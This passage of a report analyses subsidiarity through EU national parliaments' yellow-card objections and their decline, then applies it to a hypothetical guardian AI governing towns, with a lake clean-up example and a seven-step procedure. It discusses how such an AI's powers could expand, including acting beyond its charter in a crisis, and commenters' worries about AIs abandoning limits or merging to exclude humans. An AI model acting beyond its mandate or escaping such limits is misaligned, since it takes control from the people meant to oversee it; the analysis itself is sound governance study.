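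In July 2016 the Commission again kept its proposal unchanged. It answered that posting is cross-border by nature, so one state's legislation cannot settle the obligations of employers and authorities in two states. This argument is sound, but it applies to any rule on posting, good or bad, and does little to show whether the 2014 directive would have been enough.

The European Parliament and the Council made the proposal stricter before adopting it in 2018. The host country's labour law now applies after 12 months, or 18 if the employer gives a reason, instead of the proposed two years. The European Parliament concedes that this yellow card had no effect, and the Court of Justice later dismissed Hungary's and Poland's challenges to the law.

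The three outcomes match the Council's voting rules better than the number of parliamentary votes against each proposal. The posted-workers proposal drew the most votes against it but still passed, because governments could adopt it by a qualified majority and the objecting parliaments' governments were in the minority. Monti II needed unanimity, as did the prosecutor's office unless a smaller group of governments went ahead alone. Three cases are too few to prove anything, but they suggest that a yellow card works mainly as a warning that some government may use its veto. A similar card system for a guardian AI, with no veto behind it, might achieve about as much as the 2016 card against the posted-workers proposal.

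### From 84 objections a year to 14

The European Commission gives the number of reasoned opinions for each year up to 2024. The 2025 figure comes from the Commission's next annual report, as described in *Orbán Viktor és a Fidesz hangos kritikusa volt Brüsszelnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio.

| Year | Reasoned opinions | Yellow card |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 34 | |
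| 2011 | 64 | |
| 2012 | 70 | Right to strike |
| 2013 | 84 | Public prosecutor |
| 2014 | 21 | |
| 2015 | 8 | |
| 2016 | 65 | Posted workers |
| 2017 | 52 | |
| 2018 | 37 | |
| 2019 | 0 | |
| 2020 | 9 | |
| 2021 | 16 | |
| 2022 | 32 | |
| 2023 | 22 | |
| 2024 | 14 | |
| 2025 | 18 | |

Some of the variation comes from the EU's five-year election cycle. The Commission proposes fewer laws around European elections (2014, 2019 and 2024), so parliaments have less to object to. But the peaks are also getting lower. The highest annual total after the 2019 election was 32 reasoned opinions, less than half the number in 2013.

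Since 2006, parliaments have also sent the Commission opinions that do not allege a breach, under an arrangement called the political dialogue. Reasoned opinions, which do allege a breach, fell from 14% of all the opinions they sent in 2013 to under 6% (14 of 252) in 2024.

Six of those 14 came from the Riksdag, whose committees check every draft law for subsidiarity. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Annual Report 2024* (2025) list the proposals the Riksdag objected to, which ranged from traineeships to information services for river traffic. The Commission had justified the river proposal on the grounds that more than 75% of inland navigation in the EU crosses a border. That EU-wide figure may not be very informative about Sweden, but the Riksdag was the only parliament to object, and its two votes were too few to trigger a review.

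The 14 opinions concerned 11 different proposals. The company-tax proposal drew the most votes, with six, one short of the number needed for a joint reply. The chambers that objected to any proposal in 2024 had 11 votes between them, so even if they had all objected to the same one, they would not have reached the lower yellow-card threshold of 14 that applies to criminal justice.

Parliaments' activity recovered in 2025, but the number of reasoned opinions hardly did. Parliaments sent 453 opinions, of which 258 concerned proposals open to a subsidiarity check. According to Portfolio, 240 of these found no breach. The other 18 were reasoned opinions, and no proposal drew more than two. IPEX, the platform on which national parliaments exchange EU documents, lists four from the French Senate and three each from the Riksdag, the Italian Chamber of Deputies and the Romanian Senate. Five other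 parliaments and chambers sent one each. If all nine had objected to the same proposal, their 14 votes would have been just enough for a card on a criminal-justice proposal, but four too few on any other.

The procedure is a poor measure of a country's hostility to the EU. Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, attacked EU decisions throughout 2025, but its parliament sent only one reasoned opinion that year, against a plan to phase out imports of Russian gas. Slovakia's parliament was the only other one to object to the plan.

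The Brussels Times headline *EU parliaments submit record opinions as subsidiarity debate intensifies in 2025* is misleading in two ways. Parliaments sent 453 opinions in 2025, which was not a record because they had sent 663 in 2012, and few of the 2025 opinions objected on subsidiarity grounds. Ninety concerned the EU's long-term budget, where many members of parliament wanted to know how much say regions would have and how much money would go to farmers. The Commission publishes each year's figures the following year, so there is no count for 2026 yet.

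The two main sources also give different totals. The Commission's yearly figures from 2010 to 2024 add up to 528, while the European Parliament gave 577 in its resolution of November 2025. Even with all 18 opinions from 2025 added, the Commission's total is 546, which is 31 lower. The European Parliament's category, "subsidiarity checks and reasoned opinions", sounds broader than reasoned opinions alone, which may explain part of the gap. The institutions also count separately. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2024)493* (2024) reports that the European Parliament recorded 34 reasoned opinions for 2022. The Commission's own count was 32, although the two institutions' counts for 2023 and 2024 match. On either total, the average national chamber has sent less than one reasoned opinion a year.

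### Why parliaments rarely object

The most common complaint is about the deadline. Eight weeks is a short time for a committee to read a long draft, take advice and bring an opinion to a vote. COSAC's *45th Bi-annual Report*, a 2026 survey by the conference of the parliaments' European affairs committees, reports that the Italian Senate receives its government's analysis 20 days after a proposal arrives, more than a third of the way through the period. The deadline helps to explain why the numbers have always been low, but it doesn't explain why they fell, because parliaments had the same eight weeks in 2013.

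Coordination is also difficult. To reach 18 votes, at least nine parliaments must pick the same proposal out of everything the Commission sends them. The COSAC survey shows that they set their priorities separately. The Danish parliament selects 10 to 15 proposals a year for closer scrutiny, and Luxembourg's selects five or six. Thirty chambers look at each other's opinions on IPEX when they assess subsidiarity, but a chamber that discovers a neighbour's objection in the seventh week has little time to act on it. Most proposals have no active organiser, as Monti II had in the Danish parliament, and do not threaten the same interest in many countries at once, as the posted-workers proposal did in ten.

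A parliament that does object can expect little in return, as the European Parliament has complained. The Commission answers all reasoned opinions, and its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on Principles of subsidiarity* (2026) described them as an important source of information. But it added that it may be more efficient for the European Parliament and the Council to consider the objections than for the Commission to alter its proposal formally. The Commission may be right, but it is discouraging for a parliament that the institution required to review the proposal would rather leave the changes to others.

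The yearly figures partly fit this explanation. The number of reasoned opinions fell every year after the Commission rejected the objections to the posted-workers proposal in 2016, and reached zero in 2019. But the approaching election could have caused much of that fall, and the partial recovery in 2022 suggests that some parliaments had not given up.

A more favourable explanation is that the Commission's proposals have improved. It now attaches a subsidiarity assessment to important proposals that have an impact assessment, and it cites research by the European Parliament's staff that found steady improvement in how impact assessments deal with subsidiarity. The 240 opinions of 2025 that found no breach offer less support than their number suggests, because some chambers routinely write to confirm that a proposal complies. Spain's parliament, which concentrates on such checks, sent 80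 opinions that year. Some proposals still come without an assessment. The Riksdag complained in 2024 that the Commission had not prepared one for a proposal to extend the powers of Europol, the EU's police agency.

Parliaments may also have moved to less formal channels, but while written dialogue has fallen less sharply than formal objections, it hasn't grown to replace them. IPEX counted 377 contributions to the political dialogue in 2025 against the 18 reasoned opinions, and describes a steep rise in contributions and a sharp fall in reasoned opinions. The Commission's figures support the fall but not the rise. On proposals open to a subsidiarity check, parliaments sent between 273 and 314 dialogue opinions a year from 2016 to 2018, and 240 in 2025.

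National parliaments may have shifted from writing to the Commission to meeting commissioners. The Brussels Times reports that commissioners met national parliaments 171 times in 2025, the most since Ursula von der Leyen's first Commission. Before proposing the long-term budget in July 2025, the budget commissioner, Piotr Serafin, visited 11 chambers to hear what they wanted. A chamber that can put its concerns to a commissioner before there is a text has less reason to send a formal objection afterwards. Outsiders also find it much harder to learn whether a meeting changed anything than whether a formal objection did.

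Parliaments probably make little use of the procedure mainly because the reward is small and coordination is difficult, and these two problems reinforce each other. A parliament has little reason to spend committee time on an objection that will not reach the threshold, and each parliament that stays out makes the threshold harder for the others to reach. Better proposals and more meetings may account for some of the decline, but we cannot tell how much from the available figures.

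The COSAC survey also shows a weakness in the evidence that chambers use to assess subsidiarity. Thirty-one use information from their own governments, 24 use the Commission's impact assessments, and only ten consult academics or other outside analysts. A parliament that relies on the Commission's evidence will find it hard to show that the Commission is wrong, which is another reason for the towns to keep their own measurements of the river. The lower house of the Dutch parliament is trying out a remedy in which two academics assess a proposal's national effects at a very early stage.

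### Influence without a card

Defenders of the procedure argue that the number of cards understates its effect. Reasoned opinions go to the European Parliament and the Council as well as to the Commission, and the Council passes them on to the member states. They can give a minister an argument in negotiations, or warn other governments that a compromise will face opposition at home. The best example is the redesign of the prosecutor's office, which the governments carried out after the Commission refused to change its proposal.

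This defence is compatible with the European Parliament's complaint, which is about changes that the Commission makes to its own proposals. The defence is about later changes, made when the Commission no longer controls the text. Measuring those would require comparing reasoned opinions with the laws that followed, and then separating a parliament's influence from that of its government, which often wants the same thing.

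Many parliaments keep working on a proposal after they have commented on it. In the COSAC survey, 17 chambers said they always follow its progress, 13 said they do so for important proposals, and five said they do not. Twenty-one ask their government for updates. The German Bundesrat may send a second opinion if it thinks the Commission or the legislators overlooked its first.

Sometimes, though, an objection produces only a reply. In 2025 the Riksdag and the French Senate sent reasoned opinions against a proposal on supplies of critical medicines, objecting to binding European rules where national systems already worked well. According to Portfolio, the Commission answered that governments would still decide how much financial support to give. That answer is relevant to national autonomy but doesn't explain why a state with secure supplies needs the rules.

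Replies at least take the Commission some work, because officials have to draft them and the commissioners have to approve them as a group. That gives the Commission a modest reason to avoid objections. A guardian AI that could answer every town within seconds would not have that reason.

Denmark's parliament, the Folketing, shows how a parliament can have influence without using the procedure. It led the campaign against Monti II in 2012, but it sent the Commission no opinions of any kind in 2024, and IPEX lists none from it for 2025. Its European affairs committee concentrates on instructing the Danish minister before important Council negotiations. This gives the Folketing influence because the Commission's proposals cannot become law without ministers' votes.

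## Would the rule restrain a guardian more capable than every community?

Courts and parliaments have so far applied subsidiarity to human governments of roughly similar ability. A guardian AI might do almost every task of government better than any town could. Subsidiarity could restrain even such a guardian, but only if communities are measured against a fixed standard instead of against the guardian. This approach has drawbacks for people whose own community treats them badly.

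### Effectiveness and self-rule

Rost finds two grounds for subsidiarity in Follesdal's work. One is effectiveness, which puts authority at the lowest level that can use it effectively. The other is self-rule, which has value apart from its results. Between human governments, both often favor the same level, because a town usually knows its own river well and also wants to run it. They favor different levels when the higher authority is far more capable. Rost points out that effectiveness then supports giving the guardian problems that existing governments demonstrably cannot handle, which leaves self-rule as the ground for resisting pressure to give it everything else.

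In *Survey Article*, Follesdal (1998) states that powers stay with the lower units unless a central unit would be more efficient or effective. This is the formula's only condition, and a guardian that was better at everything would always meet it. In his later book, Follesdal describes subsidiarity as a rebuttable presumption for the more local unit, with the burden of argument on whoever wants to centralise. That burden helps communities when the facts are unclear, but a very capable guardian would seldom have trouble meeting it.

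The later book also discusses six justifications, including freedom, efficiency and protection from domination, and all six rest on the interests of individual people. A town has no interests apart from those of its inhabitants, so if it governs some of them badly and gives them no say, its self-rule is worth little to them. Follesdal is least convinced by versions of subsidiarity that mainly shield local units from interference, because they lack "quality control" over how local authorities treat people. He finds versions that start from persons easier to justify, but admits that they give subsidiarity weaker support.

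Suppose the lower town pipes clean water to every district except one, whose residents are not allowed to vote. The council could afford to extend the pipes but does not want to. A rule that keeps the guardian out of the town's affairs may also keep it from helping that district.

### Three ways a guardian's mandate could grow

Rost's test for giving a guardian authority requires "demonstrated incapacity" at the lower levels. Rost argues that if the guardian is more capable than every community at virtually any task, more and more problems will trivially satisfy this condition.

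Rost's conclusion follows only if people judge a water board by what the guardian could do, an assumption the argument leaves unstated. A board that kept the river drinkable last year is still capable after a better engineer arrives. But people may well come to judge it against the guardian, and Rost describes three routes by which the mandate could then expand.

The first is voluntary delegation. The towns see how well the guardian controls floods, so they vote to give it the sewers, then the roads, then the schools. Every vote is valid, but after enough of them the councils have little left to govern. The human record is mixed. In *Subsidiarity in Global Governance*, Krisch and Jachtenfuchs (2016) describe a constant rise in international authority since the Second World War, much of it delegated by states. But Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart, in a survey of research on fiscal federalism,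 report that countries are decentralising their fiscal systems further, even though globalisation, environmental crises and rising inequality might seem to favour centralisation. So governments do not always hand power upward when they have reasons to, but none of them has had the option of handing it to something better than themselves at nearly everything.

Rost proposes constitutional rigidity, which would make further delegation difficult. This would protect self-rule in the long run by limiting it now, since a town that votes to let the guardian run its sewers is also governing itself. A milder remedy would let each delegation expire unless the town renewed it, but that would work only if the town kept enough engineers to run the sewers again.

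Crises could also expand the guardian's powers. If it saved a town's water supply from a chemical spill by closing factory valves that its charter does not allow it to touch, the town would be unlikely to punish it. Rost expects successful interventions like this to win approval afterwards, and would have the communities agree on crisis protocols in advance. But nobody can foresee every emergency, and a strict protocol might require the guardian to let the chemicals reach the town. The charter could instead allow a short list of emergency actions that lapse after a few days, and state that approving one does not permit the next.

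The last route is unclear boundaries. Problems of government rarely divide neatly, and a guardian good at finding connections between them can always offer coordination as a reason to do more. The Court of Justice has accepted such arguments from EU legislators, while Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has required proof that two measures are inseparable. Rost proposes an independent body to settle boundary disputes, but that body would have to judge connections that the guardian understood better.

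Rost classifies the problem as "design-tractable", meaning that better institutions might solve it without any new political theory. The main proposal is a mandate with limits that an independent reviewer can enforce. But Rost accepts that these limits would have to hold against a system that could show that crossing them would do good. The classification is therefore optimistic unless people can still overrule the guardian.

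### Oates's theorem and a worked example

Economists have a separate case for local decisions, which also depends on what the central authority cannot do. Wallace Oates set it out in 1972 as the decentralisation theorem. The theorem covers a public good that benefits only the community providing it and costs the same at any level of government. Oates showed that if each community has the efficient amount for its own residents, total welfare is at least as high as under any uniform amount. It is usually higher, because communities want different amounts.

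The theorem compares local variety with central uniformity, so it doesn't cover a centre that gives each community a different amount. Oates largely assumed the uniformity, and critics have objected that he settled the matter by definition. His practical reason was that local governments are likely to know things about local tastes and costs that a central agency does not, but a guardian AI might know them too.

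The following example is this report's own, with invented numbers. Move the two towns to opposite shores of a lake, where each town's clean-up also benefits the other. Town i chooses an amount of clean-up, xᵢ, and its net gain is:

aᵢxᵢ + s·xⱼ − xᵢ²/2

Here aᵢ is the value town i places on each unit of its own clean-up, and s is the spillover, the value it gets from each unit the other town (j) does. The last term is the town's cost, which rises faster the more it cleans up. In this example, a is 2 for the first town and 6 for the second, which cares more about clean water, and s is 1.

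If each town decides alone, it ignores the benefit to its neighbour and cleans until one more unit would cost as much as the town itself gains. The first town stops at 2 units and the second at 6. If a centre must set one level, x, for both towns, their total net benefit is 10x − x², which is highest at 5 units. A centre that can set a different level for each town adds the neighbour's benefit to the town's own and chooses 3 and 7 units.

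| Who decides | Clean-up, first and second town | First town's gain | Second town's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each town alone | 2 and 6 | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| Centre with one uniform level | 5 and 5 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 25 |
| Centre with a tailored plan | 3 and 7 | 8.5 | 20.5 | 29 |

The uniform centre does worse than the towns, mainly because it makes the first town do far more than it wants. In general, its total exceeds theirs by s² minus the square of half the gap in tastes. The gap here is 4, so a uniform centre does better only if s is greater than 2. The tailored plan's total exceeds the towns' by s², so it does better whenever s is above zero. If there is no spillover, s is zero and the two tie, so even then efficiency gives no reason to prefer the towns.

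The exact threshold is specific to this example. *Revisiting the “Decentralization Theorem”* shows that a larger spillover can strengthen the case for local decisions if communities spend more on the public good when they decide for themselves.

Local knowledge still matters. Suppose the guardian overestimates what each unit is worth to each town by 1. It orders 4 and 8 units instead of 3 and 7, and the total drops back to 28. With a larger error, the towns would have done better alone. A guardian that tailors its orders to each town therefore improves on local decisions only if its mistakes about what people want are smaller than the spillover it corrects. Most ministries would struggle to meet this requirement, but a system that could ask every resident might not.

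The towns can also reach 29 by themselves. If each agrees to do one more unit than it would alone, they do 3 and 7, and both end up 0.5 better off, so neither has to pay the other. The agreement is hard to keep because the first town would gain 9 instead of 8.5 if it went back to 2 units while the second stayed at 7, and the second has a similar temptation. A guardian could enforce the agreement without writing it. If its charter counts agreements between communities as their own achievement, the guardian could offer nothing better here than enforcement and would have no reason to take over the planning.

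### A standard of "good enough"

Reading the insufficiency condition as a fixed standard is the most direct way to restrain a more capable guardian. If the charter sets the standard for the lake at a total of 25, the towns pass with 28, no matter whether the guardian could reach 29 or 290.

Ordinary definitions of subsidiarity support this reading. *Subsidiarity as a Normative Political Concept*, by Da Silva and Weinstock, reports that most of them apply the presumption for the closest unit only where that unit is capable of addressing the problem. "Capable" is a threshold that many units can meet at once. Oates himself later described subsidiarity this way, assigning policy to the lowest level of government "with the capacity to achieve the objectives" (quoted in Drew and Grant, *Subsidiarity: More Than a Principle of Decentralization*).

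Standards tend to rise as people learn what is possible. In 2001 the United States cut its limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. Suppliers that had complied for decades had to install new treatment, although their water had not changed. Better evidence on cancer justified the new limit. A guardian with excellent instruments could produce many such findings, most of them true, and each would cause another adequate community to be judged as failing. The communities should therefore keep the power to change the standard. The guardian would publish its findings about the water, and the communities would decide whether to raise the standard.

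A fixed standard also allows some preventable harm. Suppose the river meets the standard but still makes thirty people ill every year, and the guardian could prevent this with almost no effort or expense. Under the rule, the guardian may not intervene. It could advise the towns, but they might not take the advice. A more capable guardian would leave more good undone, so the pressure to abandon the standard would grow with its ability.

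The district without pipes shows another weakness. If the charter measures the town as a whole, the town probably passes, because most of its residents have excellent water. Even if the town failed, a literal reading of "cannot" would keep the guardian out, because the council can extend the pipes but refuses. Arkansas was likewise able to admit nine Black students to Central High School in Little Rock in 1957, but its governor used the National Guard to keep them out, until President Eisenhower sent in federal troops. A charter that let a guardian act only when the local government was unable to would have barred it from helping those students.

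One repair is to apply the standard to each person and let the guardian act when a community refuses to meet it, as well as when it cannot. This is safe only if the list of standards is short and covers only serious harms, such as having no drinkable water. Every community fails somebody in some respect, so a guardian with a long list could intervene anywhere. With a short list, the guardian would have to tolerate a great deal of ordinary unfairness, perhaps including the rule that keeps the district's residents from voting.

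### A weight for self-rule

A charter could instead keep the comparison but subtract, say, 2 units for the loss of self-rule. The tailored plan for the lake improves the total by only 1, so the guardian may not impose it. If the spillover rose to 2, the plan would gain 4 and the guardian could act. This seems sensible, because the towns keep control of matters that mainly concern themselves and lose it only when they strongly affect each other.

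A guardian can become capable enough to overcome any fixed weight. So far the guardian has had the same clean-up technology as the towns. If it could do the same work for a tenth less, its best plan would yield about 32.2, more than 4 above what the towns achieve with their old methods. Even a 4% saving would overcome the weight of 2. A guardian slightly better at engineering could therefore take control of the lake even though nothing about the lake had changed.

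Combining interventions into one plan causes a similar problem. If the charter gives the loss of self-rule a weight of 2, ten separate interventions that each gain 1 all fail. A single plan containing all ten gains 10 and passes if the charter counts the loss only once. The drafters would need a weight for each power that a community loses. The weight should probably also rise as the community loses more powers, because giving up control of the sewers matters less to a council that still runs everything else.

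No theory supplies the right weight. *Subsidiarity and the Allocation of Governmental Powers* argues that subsidiarity alone gives no guidance on many issues, and that allocating powers really depends on balancing the interests behind it. If so, charters with weights of 2 and 20 would create very different guardians, although both could claim to respect subsidiarity. The communities would have to choose the weight politically, and should do so before the guardian has anything to gain from the choice.

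Rost treats self-rule as more than a factor to be weighed against better results, so a guardian cannot override it merely by showing that it is more capable. Being a better engineer would not entitle the guardian to overrule the towns. But if self-rule can never yield to better results, the guardian also has to stay out when the stakes are very high, so the charter would still need exceptions.

A weight can also work against the people whom self-rule leaves out. If piped water would improve life in the district by 1.5 units, a weight of 2 for the town's self-rule blocks the guardian, even though the district's residents have no share in that self-rule. In a paper on inequality within federations, Follesdal offers a reasonable limit. He argues that people's interest in equal shares of income and wealth may be weighed against their interest in the political control their own unit has, provided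 that the resulting inequalities do not cause misery, domination or unfair procedures. On that view, the weight would not apply to the district, which has dirty water and no vote, but it would still apply to a town that had voted, with everyone taking part, to spend less on water than its neighbours.

### Helping before replacing

A duty to help, like the one in Catholic teaching, would restore much of the effect of the weight for self-rule. Suppose the guardian gives the towns its cheaper clean-up method instead of using it as a reason to take over. The towns, still deciding separately, would then reach about 31.1, compared with 32.2 under the guardian's plan. The difference of about 1.1 is less than the weight of 2, so the rule again keeps the guardian out. Most of the guardian's advantage came from the method, which it could share without taking charge.

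The duty is much older than the encyclicals. Follesdal finds a version of it in the Confucian philosopher Mencius, who gave the family the first responsibility for people unable to care for themselves, then the community, and then the ruler. The ruler could not tax families too heavily for them to do their part, and had to help people who could not support themselves and keep granaries as a last resort. Such granaries existed under the Song and Ming dynasties, and officials who neglected them faced punishment, although Follesdal adds that rulers generally did not follow Mencius's teaching.

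The duty to help can conflict with the duty not to interfere when a community is failing its own members. The council might spend money meant for the district's water elsewhere, and might use better monitoring equipment to control the residents. Help also takes time, and residents would keep drinking dirty water while the guardian tried to persuade the council. Mencius's version handles this somewhat better, because the ruler had a duty to destitute people as well as to the bodies that had failed them. A guardian could likewise help the residents build their own pipes without taking over the council.

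A common minimum would go further. *Tobin Meets Oates* considers people who care whether others have enough of a particular good. It finds that, for a relevant range of such preferences, the most efficient system has the central government provide a common minimum, which local governments may add to from their own resources. A guardian that worked this way would guarantee everyone basic drinking water and let each town decide whether to provide anything better.

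The minimum still has to be low enough. On the lake, a required minimum of 3 units would make the first town do one unit more than it chose for itself, while the second town would stay at 6. The total would rise from 28 to 28.5, half of what the tailored plan gains, but the first town would be half a unit worse off than when it decided alone. If the guardian pays for the minimum, it avoids this burden, but a council that dislikes the district then has even less reason to lay pipes there, because it knows that the guardian will do it.

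### Tang's many small guardians

All these replies assume one guardian above all the communities. In *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*, Audrey Tang instead proposes many small AI systems, each responsible for one place or task. Tang, who was Taiwan's first digital minister, presented the idea at DeepMind in September 2025. The systems are called Kami, after the spirits that Shinto associates with a particular river, forest or tree. A river's Kami looks after the river and does not seek to manage the forest.

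Tang does not expect an AI to be so modest by nature. People would have to build in the limits, including caps on its resources, a shutdown date, pacts against expansion, and a requirement for new democratic authorization before its scope changes. Tang also applies subsidiarity between the AIs themselves. A national system should not interfere with a city's unless the city truly cannot solve the problem. This insufficiency condition does not compare the two systems' abilities, so a national system would gain no extra powers by being more capable.

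The project's website, Civic AI, illustrates this with a flood-relief bot. Its licence lasts six weeks, and it deletes people's data after 90 days unless they agree to a transfer. When a housing problem crosses a border, the bot passes it to a regional system and records the reason and the duration. At the end it hands its maps, tests and institutional records to the housing office and shuts down. Elsewhere the site recommends practising such handovers twice a year, which would show whether a town could still manage without its AI. The site also warns that a system can gain too much power without leaving its own field, and recommends that outsiders verify the resource caps.

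This is a more promising answer to Rost than a single guardian with a strict charter, because no one system has to be better than every community at everything. Rost also suggests that any workable proposal would probably need several AI systems that check each other. But Tang's limits do not block all three of Rost's routes. Requiring fresh democratic authority stops a system from enlarging its own scope, but voters can still grant it one new task after another, which is how voluntary delegation works. Boundary disputes also remain. In its FAQ, Civic AI concedes that subsidiarity does not settle who draws the boundaries of "local" or who has the authority to escalate a problem.

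A more basic objection from commenters on Tang's talk was that a group of AIs that abandons its limits, deliberately or through misalignment, gains a large advantage over those that keep theirs. One commenter added that powerful AIs might bargain with each other and in effect merge, leaving humans out. Another thought this far from certain, because constantly updating one enormous network might take so much energy that many specialised systems would be more efficient. Tang replied that limits can be stable where defence is easier than attack, and that people should use technology to create such conditions.

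That reply depends on defence being no harder than attack, which nobody can yet promise. Civic AI claims only partial protection, arguing that thousands of separate, locally owned systems have no central point that an attacker could capture. If defence were harder, somebody would have to stop the system that broke its limits, and the obvious candidate would be a guardian with authority over all the others. Tang rejects a bigger AI that rules the smaller ones. A guardian whose only common rule was that no AI may exceed its mandate would be much narrower than one that also looked after rivers, but it would have to be strong enough to enforce that rule.

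Local systems also serve the people who control them. If the council owns the town's water system, the system may supply every district well except the one the council dislikes. The project has some answers. It sets basic rights that communities may not trade away, treats churches, unions and neighbourhood associations as the main actors, and requires that people have a say in decisions that affect their lives, even if a machine could decide better. It also lets a local system pass upward any threat to life, safety or livelihood that it cannot deal with. Dirty water in the district would qualify, but being denied a vote might not, and a system under the council's control might never report either.

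The last protection is the right to leave, which Civic AI calls the ultimate check on anyone who uses these systems to push an agenda. This right would let a community take its data and tools to another provider. It would help a family in the district less, because they would need money to move and another town willing to take them in.

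## Could a machine apply the test?

A guardian AI that enforced common rules every day would have to apply the subsidiarity test itself, at least at first, because no panel of people could hear every matter in time. Much of the test involves measurement and forecasting, which a capable system might do well. The rest involves choices about how much failure people should tolerate, which the communities would have to make before the guardian started work. Officials and economists have both tried to turn the test into answerable questions, but both left some of these choices open.

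### The assessment grid

In November 2017 the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, set up a task force on subsidiarity under his deputy Frans Timmermans. The other six members came from national parliaments and from the Committee of the Regions, the EU's advisory assembly of local and regional politicians. Their report, the European Commission's *Active Subsidiarity* (2018), found that the bodies that check subsidiarity had no common method. The Commission had its own guidance, the Committee used a grid of questions, and each national parliament had its own approach. The task force recommended one grid for everyone, which it based on the Committee's work, according to the European Committee of the Regions' *Practical guide on monitoring compliance with the subsidiarity principle* (2024).

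The grid begins with conferral and ends with proportionality. In between, it has seven questions about whether the member states can sufficiently achieve the objective and five about whether the Union can achieve it better. The seven include whether the problem crosses borders, whether it is widespread or confined to a few states, and whether the states are "overstretched". The five cover points such as economies of scale, legal clarity and the benefits of replacing different national rules with "a more homogenous policy approach".

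The grid is useful as a checklist because it separates the insufficiency condition from the comparative condition and requires both to be met. But it sets no threshold for any answer and has no rule for combining them. If a problem crosses borders but affects only three states, two of which could deal with it, two conscientious officials could give identical answers and still disagree about the result. A machine could always produce a result, but only by supplying the missing thresholds and weights itself, perhaps without anyone noticing.

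Some of the questions also contain assumptions that critics of the EU would dispute. Counting uniformity as a benefit invites the circular reasoning that Davies objected to. The phrase "acting alone" in the question on insufficiency leaves out the towns' joint water board. Another question is whether the benefits of EU action outweigh the loss of competence for the states and their regions. Answering it requires a weight for self-rule, but the question provides neither a number nor a unit.

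The task force concluded that the EU added value in every area where it was already active, so it found no powers to return to the member states. It met only seven times and left the review of individual laws for later, so its finding is more a general impression than a result. A guardian AI that reviewed its own powers this way would probably reach much the same conclusion.

The European Commission's annual report for 2024 shows what evidence can look like. One of the proposals the Riksdag objected to was on services that tell boat crews about traffic and conditions on the waterways. For that proposal, the Commission cited the 75% of inland navigation that crosses a border and the risk that national systems would diverge.

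The 75% figure is good evidence on the question about borders, but not on whether the states were coping. The states along the Rhine have managed navigation through a joint commission since the nineteenth century, and the share of traffic that crosses borders would be the same however well their cooperation worked. A machine with ship-tracking data could produce better evidence by estimating how many hours crews lose at each border because the systems on either side don't match, and how much of that loss would remain if the neighbouring states agreed on a common format. Someone would still have to decide how much lost time justifies EU action, but these estimates would be closer to what the European Parliament demanded in November 2025, when it called for quantified evidence of need and a comparison between member states before any harmonisation.

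### The economists' test

A more exact test comes from economics. Ederveen, Gelauff and Pelkmans (2006), in *Assessing subsidiarity*, a paper for the Dutch research bureau CPB, set out three steps:

1. Check whether the communities' decisions affect one another, or whether providing the service on a larger scale would be cheaper. If neither is true, the matter stays with the communities.
2. Check whether the communities could cooperate voluntarily and whether that cooperation would be credible. If so, the matter still stays with them.
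3. If not, let the higher level act, but only as far as necessary, and leave the implementation to the lower level where possible.

The second step clearly improves on the grid because it counts the water board as the towns' own achievement. Ederveen and colleagues also explain that cooperation has low credibility and is unlikely to last when the parties cannot see whether the others are complying, when each has a strong incentive to cheat, and when nobody seems able or willing to punish a cheat.

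A machine could calculate how large a fine is needed to deter cheating. In the earlier example of two towns on a lake, each could gain 0.5 by secretly cleaning up one unit less than they had agreed. A fine deters this if the fine multiplied by the chance of detection is greater than 0.5. If the towns detect one breach in four, the fine has to be above 2. If they detect nine in ten, a fine of 0.56 is enough. A guardian could therefore make the agreement credible by supplying better monitoring, without taking control of the lake.

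But the economists' test has no standard of "good enough". Ederveen and colleagues think subsidiarity is neutral about how much to centralise and calls for a cost-benefit analysis instead of a preference for lower levels. Centralisation is justified if the spillovers or savings are large enough compared with the differences in what communities want. Someone still has to decide what counts as "enough", as they do with "sufficiently" in the treaty.

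The basic test also assumes that every government serves its people and makes policy without cost, that the centre treats all communities alike, and that a single planner decides at each level. When the three economists relax these assumptions, the answers become less clear. Central officials may want more power for its own sake. Lobbyists may capture either level, and which is more vulnerable depends on the policy. Local governments can also learn from each other's experiments, an advantage lost if the centre runs everything the same way.

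Differences in what people want can at least be measured. The paper reproduces a 2004 survey of 25 member states in which an average of 37% of people wanted decisions on health and social security made at European level. The figure was 7% in Finland and 70% in Cyprus. A guardian could run such a survey every week, but the results would not determine how much Cypriots' wishes should count in Finland.

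A later policy brief, EconPol's *EU Budget Reforms* (2018), used similar criteria: free riding, economies of scale and differences between voters. It applied them both to tasks that might move up to the EU and to tasks that might move back to the states. A guardian AI's procedure should also allow tasks to be handed back, because otherwise the guardian's powers could only grow.

### A procedure in seven steps

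The procedure below combines the useful parts of the grid and the economists' test with the safeguards from earlier sections. The guardian must follow the steps in order, and it stops if it lacks the power to act or if the communities can meet the standard themselves.

| Step | What a machine could measure | What people must decide beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm that the power exists | How well the matter fits the charter's wording and past rulings | The list of powers, and who benefits when the wording is unclear |
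| 2. Fix the objective | Who suffers harm, where, and how badly | Which harms count |
| 3. Set the standard of sufficiency | What different standards would cost and prevent | What is good enough, and how sure the guardian must be that a community falls short |
| 4. Estimate what communities can achieve alone, together and with help | Past results, resources, incentives to cheat, the likely effect of help | How much help the guardian owes, and how long it must wait |
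| 5. Compare this with what the guardian would achieve | The likely results of its plan, including its own mistakes | Which advantages count, and the weight for self-rule |
| 6. Choose the least intrusive act that works | The effect of each option | Which options are more intrusive than others |
| 7. Set an end date | Whether the original reason still holds | The longest permitted duration, and who may renew it |

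The order matters most for the second and third steps. If the guardian could see how well a town was doing before anyone set the standard, it could choose one that the town would fail. The communities should therefore set standards for whole classes of cases, long before any particular town is under review.

### A laboratory in the upper town

Suppose the upper town has a university laboratory that studies a dangerous airborne virus. An escape could infect people throughout the federation. In 2004 the SARS virus escaped from a virology institute in Beijing and infected nine people, one of whom died. The figures below for the upper town's laboratory are hypothetical.

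The charter lets the guardian prevent infections from spreading between communities, so it may act before an outbreak. If the charter mentioned only the response to an outbreak, the guardian would not have this power, and it should not be able to claim it by arguing that prevention is cheaper. The objective is to prevent anyone outside the town from catching the virus because of the laboratory, not to make every laboratory follow the same rules.

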